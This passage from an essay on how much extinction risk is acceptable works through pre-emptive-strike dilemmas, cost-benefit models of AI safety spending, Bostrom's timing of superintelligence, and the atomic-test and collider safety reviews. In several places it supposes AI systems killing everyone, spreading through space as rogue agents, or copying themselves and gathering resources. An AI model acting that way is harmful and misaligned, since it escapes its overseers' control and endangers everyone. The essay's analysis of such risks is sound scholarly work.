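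Neither answer seems right. The first would let humanity exterminate a peaceful neighbour because of a 6% chance that it would attack. The second would forbid humanity to defend itself against a certain attack, on the grounds that its enemy's survival matters as much as its own. People normally think that attackers lose some of their protection against being killed, but that those who merely might attack do not. Even if an attack were certain, the other side's children would not be guilty, so humanity would still have to look for a defence that spared them.

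The other civilisation may be doing the same calculation. Bergström (2016), reviewing *Here Be Dragons*, explains that Häggström considers it irresponsible to send messages to the stars because aliens may be hostile and might, for instance, exterminate humanity to stop it from becoming a danger to them. If each side knows that the other will strike once it puts the risk above 5%, each has good reason to put the risk that high, so a rule meant to protect both civilisations would make each more dangerous to the other.

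Freezing our descendants' values could also be a safety measure, if changed values might lead them to destroy themselves. Attempting it could be worth a 5% risk now if it removed a larger risk later. If the attempt succeeded, it would kill nobody, but it would permanently lock in the moral mistakes of whoever made the decision.

### If another civilisation would take our place

If another civilisation might take our place, as MacAskill suggests, human extinction matters less for the far future to someone who values civilisations equally. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* divides this idea into two hypotheses, that other civilisations will eventually use most of the resources humanity would have used, and that they will produce about as much value with them. If others use the resources with probability s, and create a fraction u of the value we would have, the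 expected loss to the far future from human extinction is only 1 − su of that value.

In a 2023 comment quoted in the essay, MacAskill considered higher chances of replacement than he gave in 2025. He thought 90% was a reasonable estimate both for the chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth and for the chance that aliens would settle the same region of space. If those chances are independent and the replacements are as good as humanity, extinction would reduce long-term value by only 1%. Maxime Riche, who has studied the question, thinks replacement lowers the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, unless intelligent life is more common than his current best guess. Ord replied to MacAskill that humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect.

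The replacements might also be better or worse than humanity. The essay quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who thinks a civilisation descended from bonobos could be more compassionate than ours, and one descended from chimpanzees much less. He leans towards expecting replacements to be less compassionate, because humans value compassion highly and another species would probably value something else more. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, mentions factory farming and genocide as reasons for pessimism about humans, and adds that nobody can settle the matter with a sample of one species.

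Even after accounting for replacement, the president's calculation can still favor attacking Germany. If replacement reduces the attack's benefit by a factor of ten, the benefit falls from 10 billion expected lives to 1 billion. With MacAskill's two figures of 90%, it falls to 100 million, which is still slightly more than the 84 million people the attack would kill.

The possibility that aliens would settle space if humans died out changes which risks matter most for the far future. A rogue AI that spread through space might stop them, while a pandemic that killed only humans would not. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* therefore argues that risks like rogue AI deserve more effort than others. Preventing such a pandemic would still save everyone alive now.

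Those 8 billion deaths would be just as bad if aliens were going to settle the galaxy, because new lives do not make up for deaths. The same idea of replacement could also make the destruction of Germany look less serious, since other people would resettle the country and the world's population might recover within a few generations. If it is monstrous to discount the Germans' deaths for that reason, it is hard to see why humanity's death would matter less because aliens would replace it.

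### Preferring one's own species

Some people will answer that humanity's survival matters more to them simply because they are human. Bergström objects that Häggström gives no argument that human survival is valuable, and that an evolutionary explanation of why people value it would not show they are right to. But people do not usually need such an argument to care about their own families. A mother may rescue her own child from a fire before two strangers' children without believing that her child is more valuable from an impartial point of view.

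This kind of partiality justifies spending humanity's own money on its survival, but not killing others for it. The mother may save her child first, but she may not push the other children into the fire to clear a path. If sharing a species were reason enough to destroy a harmless alien civilisation, sharing a nationality would give an American president a similar reason to destroy Germany.

### The chance of a mistake

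A leader who concludes that they must destroy a country to save humanity has probably made a mistake. Suppose the CIA now tells the president that the madman is certain to succeed, and that stopping him means killing 84 million people. If only one in a thousand such reports is true, and false reports involve no danger, the attack prevents 8 million expected deaths and causes 84 million, though it might seem justified to a president who believes the report. Counting only people alive now, the report would need about a 1% chance of being right for the attack to save more lives than it took.

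Errors can also make a real danger look small, so leaders cannot ignore every frightening report. Still, a government that already hates or fears another country has a motive to believe the worst about it, and nobody can reverse the killing if the report turns out to be false.

This is a good practical argument, but it is not enough without a side constraint. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a report with one chance in a thousand of being right represents 10 trillion expected deaths, so doubt about the report makes almost no difference to the result. The more future lives leaders count, the less the possibility of error protects the people they are thinking of killing.

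### Threatening war to prevent a catastrophe

Two real proposals raise similar problems, though neither called for destroying a whole society. By 1958 Bertrand Russell preferred communist rule to nuclear war, but in the late 1940s, while only the United States had atomic bombs, he had argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He hoped the Soviet government would give way, but he knew that anyone who makes a threat must be prepared to carry it out. He later denied having held this view, then acknowledged it in a BBC interview in 1959.

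Russell feared that a later war, with both sides heavily armed, would be far worse than an early one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that threatening the Soviet Union had a 30% chance of causing a war that killed 20 million people and a 70% chance of working, which would remove a 20% chance of a later war that killed a billion. The threat would then cause 6 million expected deaths and prevent 140 million. The case for it would depend almost entirely on the forecast of the later war. Carrying out the threat before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 would have meant killing Soviet civilians who had no say in Stalin's policy, to prevent a war that, perhaps by luck, never happened.

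Eliezer Yudkowsky made a comparable proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods. He called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He also said they should give preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He later explained that he was not calling for a nuclear first strike. He wanted states to enforce an agreement with conventional force, even if this carried some risk of nuclear war, and he opposed violence by individuals.

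Yudkowsky's proposal resembles Bostrom's pre-emptive strike more than the attack on Germany. The target is a building, the country has been warned, and the strike succeeds even if everyone inside escapes. The argument for it also doesn't depend on counting future people. Suppose an airstrike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people, or 200 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, the strike would save more lives than it took, in expectation, if the data centre had more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is well above that, but if the risk were 0.1%, the strike would take 25 times as many expected lives as it saved.

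Counting future people lowers the level of risk from the data centre that would justify the airstrike. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the nuclear war would end humanity, so that the airstrike carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the strike is worthwhile if the data centre's risk is above about 0.1%, because the 2 billion deaths in a war that humanity survived hardly affect the total. Lowering the threshold from 2.5% to 0.1% would matter a great deal to those 2 billion people, many of them in countries that had neither built the data centre nor bombed it.

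The same month, a Twitter user asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to stop a dangerous superintelligence. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post. If the alternative were the certain death of everyone, any outcome with survivors would be better. But if the AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, sacrificing nearly all of the 8 billion people alive to stop it would lose about ten times as many of their lives as it could be expected to save.

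## Setting a level by costs and benefits

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on safety or whether a new technology is worth its dangers, but they rarely have to choose between killing some people and losing everyone. Economists approach the first two questions by asking how people value changes in their own risk of dying.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a country has 10 million people, and each would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 billion to prevent 1,000 expected deaths, or $7 million per death. Economists call this amount per expected death prevented the value of a statistical life. It is not the price at which anyone would sell their own life. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by observing how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra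 pay they demand for dangerous jobs.

Suppose the country can cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill half its people by 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent 5,000 expected deaths (0.001 × 5 million), so the country should pay up to $35 billion, or $3,500 per person. If cutting the risk by another 0.1 points would cost $50 billion, the country should accept the remaining risk. On this method, the acceptable level of risk is the point at which reducing it further would cost more than it is worth, so the level falls when safety becomes cheaper.

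Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to the United States. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovered. They put the total risk at about 17% over a century, using Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%). If that risk is constant over the century, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

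Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures including new vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would prevent 181,500 expected deaths in a population of 330 million.

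The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for preventing a death is $7 million, which makes preventing those deaths worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and counting only those years still gives $517 billion, so the package is worth buying even for people who care nothing about future generations or foreigners.

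The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible but only a judgement, and their cautious calculation leaves little room for error. If the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, it would be worth $323 billion and would fail the test. If they used the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, it would pass at anything above 0.025 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the package worth about $8 trillion with these figures.

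The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

### Why governments need not be longtermists

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not adopt strong longtermism. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies of people trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing it on them.

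They think an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures against AI disasters and pandemics already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures tend to overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from such a pathogen is then 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point, but a second measure that halves the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

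This illustrates diminishing returns, but it will not satisfy someone who counts all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. They would value a quarter of a percentage point at 25 trillion expected lives, so they would still want the second measure at almost any price. Shulman and Thornley's appeal to compromise is a better argument. Longtermists are more likely to win the public's trust if they promise not to push governments beyond what citizens will pay for, and a modest policy does more good than an extreme one if governments would adopt only the modest one.

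The two policies differ most on refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so counting only people's own safety gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would therefore also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists would be free to persuade people to pay more.

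### How much to spend on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks for the best total amount to spend. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly output (GDP) per person.

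But spending may not remove the whole risk. In Jones's main example, a 1% risk of extinction arrives once, after ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. They accept the remaining risk because 0.5 percentage points can't be removed and removing the other 0.17 would cost too much.

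Jones made up the figures for how much spending reduces the risk, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk in his main example were 0.1% instead of 1%, people should accept it. At 1%, they should spend 29.5% of GDP if they also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

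Spending 15.8% of GDP would mean more than $4 trillion a year in the United States alone, and it is hard to imagine researchers using that much money well. The case for spending about 1% is more convincing because it holds under a wide range of assumptions. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

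### Risks taken for a gain

Deciding whether to accept a danger for the sake of a benefit needs a different calculation. Let U₀ be welfare without the gamble and U₁ be welfare if the gamble succeeds, and give extinction a value of zero. A gamble with probability p of extinction has an expected value of (1 − p)U₁. This exceeds U₀ as long as p is below

p = 1 − U₀/U₁.

If success would raise welfare from 100 to 125, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. If success would raise welfare only to 101, the limit is about 1%. Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% fits the formula if answering humanity's greatest questions would make the future about 2% better.

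The U's measure welfare, which rises more slowly than income. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones then varies the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare has no upper limit. If γ is 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling that Americans are already close to.

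With today's consumption set at 1, welfare at consumption c is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, 7 − 1/c when γ is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ is 3. Each gives a value of 6 today. Putting these into the formula gives the largest risk worth taking for an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, if the alternative is to stay at today's level for ever:

| Consumption rises to | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
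| Twice today's level | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Infinity | any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Jones finds the first result in the bottom row unappealing, and that result is a good reason to doubt that γ is as low as 1. Someone with a γ of 2 would refuse a 15% risk of extinction even for infinite wealth.

### Growth and longer lives

In the first of Jones's two models, people can run an advanced AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. They should run it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they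 should not start at all, because the stopping point falls to five times a year's consumption and a year of life is already worth six.

The second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. These are the largest risks worth taking:

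| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the limit is half the 14.3% in the previous table, because this case assumes people would also grow richer without AI.

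Longer lives make such a difference because their value isn't limited by the ceiling on what wealth can add to welfare. A second car adds less to someone's welfare than the first, but a second healthy century may be as good as the first. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as being "in the same units" because both change how many years people live. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and without discounting, a 50% chance of extinction would exactly cancel that gain. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year, which makes the extra century worth less. Halving the death rate then justifies a 25% risk by itself, so every figure for longer lives is above 25%.

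These limits come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that people might do better to wait until the technology is safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include this option and economic growth that does not depend on AI.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives longer lives even more weight. He counts only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their expected years of life if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery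 for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The limit of 97% applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom also considers a case with the same hopes for longer life in which people can wait. Each year, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion and 2.5% of the population dies. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his equations imply launching once the risk falls to about 19%. If it halves the risk each year, they imply waiting until the risk reaches about 3.4%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about nine years in the first case and four in the second.

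Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. Many versions of his model therefore favour building such a system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so the model favours a shorter pause when their interests get extra weight. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military or secret programmes, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

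One problem is the value Bostrom places on very long lives. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he makes each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. But if the curvature he takes from health economics (0.26) is applied directly to lifespans, a person should still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Few people would take that bet either, so 0.26 is probably too low.

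Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects more strongly to leaving out future generations. Many living people care about what happens after they die, and the calculation ignores this concern. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as just the result of a calculation.

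In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and therefore worth examining separately. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means nobody should treat 97% as the risk humanity ought to accept.

Counting future people can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Giving 8 billion people 1,360 more years each would add about 11 trillion years of life. If 10¹⁶ future people would each live for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁸ years of life. On those figures, the gain to people alive today justifies an extinction risk of at most about one in 90,000.

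The limit rises again if superintelligence would also lengthen the lives of future people. When Jones halves the death rate for all generations and discounts the future very little, he gets an acceptable risk above 90%, even with a γ of 3. That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a ten-year delay would make the technology much safer, future generations would lose almost nothing from the delay, but many people alive today would die before it ended. Bostrom described this conflict between speed and safety in 2003.

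### A minister's view

Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving Australian minister, gave a lecture in May 2026 that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. He argues that extinction differs from even a terrible recession or war because there is no recovery from it. Drawing on Jones, he adds that spending on safety can be worthwhile even if we give no weight to future people.

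In much of the lecture, Leigh explains why governments spend too little anyway. Future people cannot pay for their own survival, and each country would rather others paid. Companies earn more from powerful technology than from safeguards that also protect their competitors, and voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster. Leigh wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the "hazard rate", the chance that humanity's future ends in a given period. He says that a society which doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made "a much less impressive bargain" than it appears from its national accounts.

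The starting risk determines how bad that bargain is. With a γ of 2, doubling consumption raises welfare from 6 to 6.5. If the risk of extinction doubles from 1% to 2%, expected welfare still rises, from 5.94 to 6.37. If it doubles from 10% to 20%, expected welfare falls from 5.4 to 5.2. Leigh does not propose a limit, but to answer his question governments would at least have to look for the increase in extinction risk before welcoming the gain in consumption.

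### Where the method breaks down

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce small risks, and it stops making sense for large ones. Someone who pays $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death usually cannot pay $7 million to avoid certain death. At $7 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth about 80 times the country's yearly GDP. Money also cannot compensate for extinction, because nobody would be left to spend it. The method is reasonable for pricing a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, but not for pricing everyone's death.

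Jones also points out that in his models, the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction are equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, his limits are too high. The limits also vary between people. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 29% for infinite wealth, twice the limit for an average American. But the two cannot choose different levels of risk, since extinction would kill them both.

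The discount rate alone can decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. At 7% a year, the $1.27 trillion benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would shrink to about $1.5 billion if it arrived after a century. Leigh notes that at 5%, the life of Christopher Columbus would count for more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it, but that is no reason to care less about a death that happens later. Yet a rate near zero also has drastic results. Jones finds that if AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does.

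The probabilities are even less certain. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the limit is 29%, Jones's figure for fast growth and longer lives with a γ of 2, the gamble might be acceptable on the first estimate but would not be on the other two.

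Cost-benefit analysis is more trustworthy when it supports buying protection than when it supports taking a risk, because mistakes about safety spending are less serious. A government that underestimates the danger of a new AI system could allow a launch that kills everyone. If it instead overestimates the danger and buys Shulman and Thornley's package, it wastes up to $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American, and still gets better vaccines.

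Competition makes that permission even more dangerous. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the limit is 5% and a new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Five companies estimate the risk honestly, and four get figures between 8% and 15%. The fifth gets 4%, which is below the limit, so it launches the system.

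## Numerical limits that have been proposed or used

### The first atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told his colleague Arthur Compton that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

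The best-known safety calculation dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. Even then, they calculated that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. But they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Häggström compares this recommendation with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for more research, and released it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 1946 report, which came too late to influence the test, but the physicists of 1945 had even less evidence.

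The best-known number comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl S. Buck in 1959. According to her account, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

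Probably no one ever calculated such a figure. When a radiation physicist repeated it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about it again in 2000, and reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent adds that the 1946 analysis gives no basis for deriving a probability. The number has also changed in retelling. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, and a historian interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* as three in ten million.

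Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since he never corrected Buck in public. If so, it shows what one of the project's leaders considered tolerable, at least looking back 14 years later. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such risk to build the bomb. There is no good evidence that a numerical limit decided whether the test went ahead.

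In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to test nitrogen fusion and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the safety calculation was right. Bomb designers did, however, miscalculate the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They expected between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

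### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in *Scientific American* that such collisions might conceivably create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, growing until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but newspapers reported on the possibility. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

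In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory to assess the risk from the collider. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small strangelets to last long enough, the collider to produce one, and that strangelet to be negatively charged. They considered each of these unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They saw no reason to delay the collider, but in the revised version they explicitly declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

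Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), a group at the European laboratory CERN, did produce a number in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They noticed a weakness in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits the Moon so fast that any strangelet it made would fly off and probably break up in its next collision. Two beams meeting head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest, which would be more dangerous. The group therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so such strangelets must be very rare.

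From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that each gold collision has less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk would be less than two in a billion. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent points out that this conclusion does not follow. A risk of two in a billion per year would give the collider about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years. Over the collider's planned ten years, the limit allowed a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. Kent doubts that the American government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and he guesses that most people would accept fewer than ten deaths. De Rújula called the idea of multiplying the risk by the world's population "absurd"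 when a journalist asked him about it.

The first version of the American review made a worse error by claiming "a comfortable margin of error" even under its least favourable assumptions. Under those assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was below about one in 10,000, which would be 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised the reviewers, they removed the phrase and refined the calculation, which lowered the bound to one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

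The Moon's survival is weak evidence even for that limit of one in 100,000. If the risk were that high, cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon since it formed, and Kent calculates that the Moon would still have a 37% chance of being intact. To be 95% confident in the limit, the reviewers would have had to raise it about threefold.

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent says that if current physics is right, the risk was zero. His criticism applies to people who found the limits reassuring by themselves, and it does not affect the theoretical arguments. It succeeds against the CERN group, which had deliberately avoided relying on theory. It matters less for Jaffe and colleagues, whose revised review relied on theory. However, Kent understood that the government had authorised the collider based partly on their first version,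 and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation after the revision. RHIC began operating in 2000.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered a simpler standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and perhaps one such impact in ten would kill everyone. An experiment passes the test if its risk of killing everyone is below about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that one danger does not justify adding another, just as the fact that everyone alive will die within about 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk. He also notes that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so they may not have to accept even the natural risk.

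### When the safety argument is wrong

Kent had made a related point in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Scientists usually ignore a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being true, but when they try to rule out the end of the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible". In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this thought into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

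P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. Even if the risk were zero when the argument is sound, the total would still be one in a million.

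Ord and his co-authors support their figure of one in 1,000 with evidence of how often scientific work contains mistakes. One statistical model of medical journals suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group's argument about strangelets has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Mistakes can occur in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team used imperial units and another used metric. They can also occur in the model, as with Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it hot.

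The collider reviews also had a flaw that no one found until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If high-energy collisions often destroyed planets, the only people able to study the question would be on surviving planets, and they would also see a long history without disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and got a reassuringly low risk of less than 10⁻¹² per year.

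CERN's much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the same worry, this time mostly about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced as many such collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. One objection is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider could stay. The review answered that the Earth would stop any electrically charged black hole, and that extremely dense white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist, would stop a neutral one. CERN's management had commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

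Ellis and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That number could only be the chance that the LHC destroys the Earth assuming the physics and the calculation are both right, because no human argument is reliable enough to support so low a figure for the overall chance.

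*Probing the Improbable* calculates how safe the LHC must be for someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and his co-authors saw no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that CERN's review should not be the final word.

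This conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which the paper acknowledges is unknown. A mistake in a safety argument does not make an experiment dangerous. A bridge will probably stand even if there is an error in the proof that it will. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, the total chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death. The formula therefore shows that Mangano was too confident, but not that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

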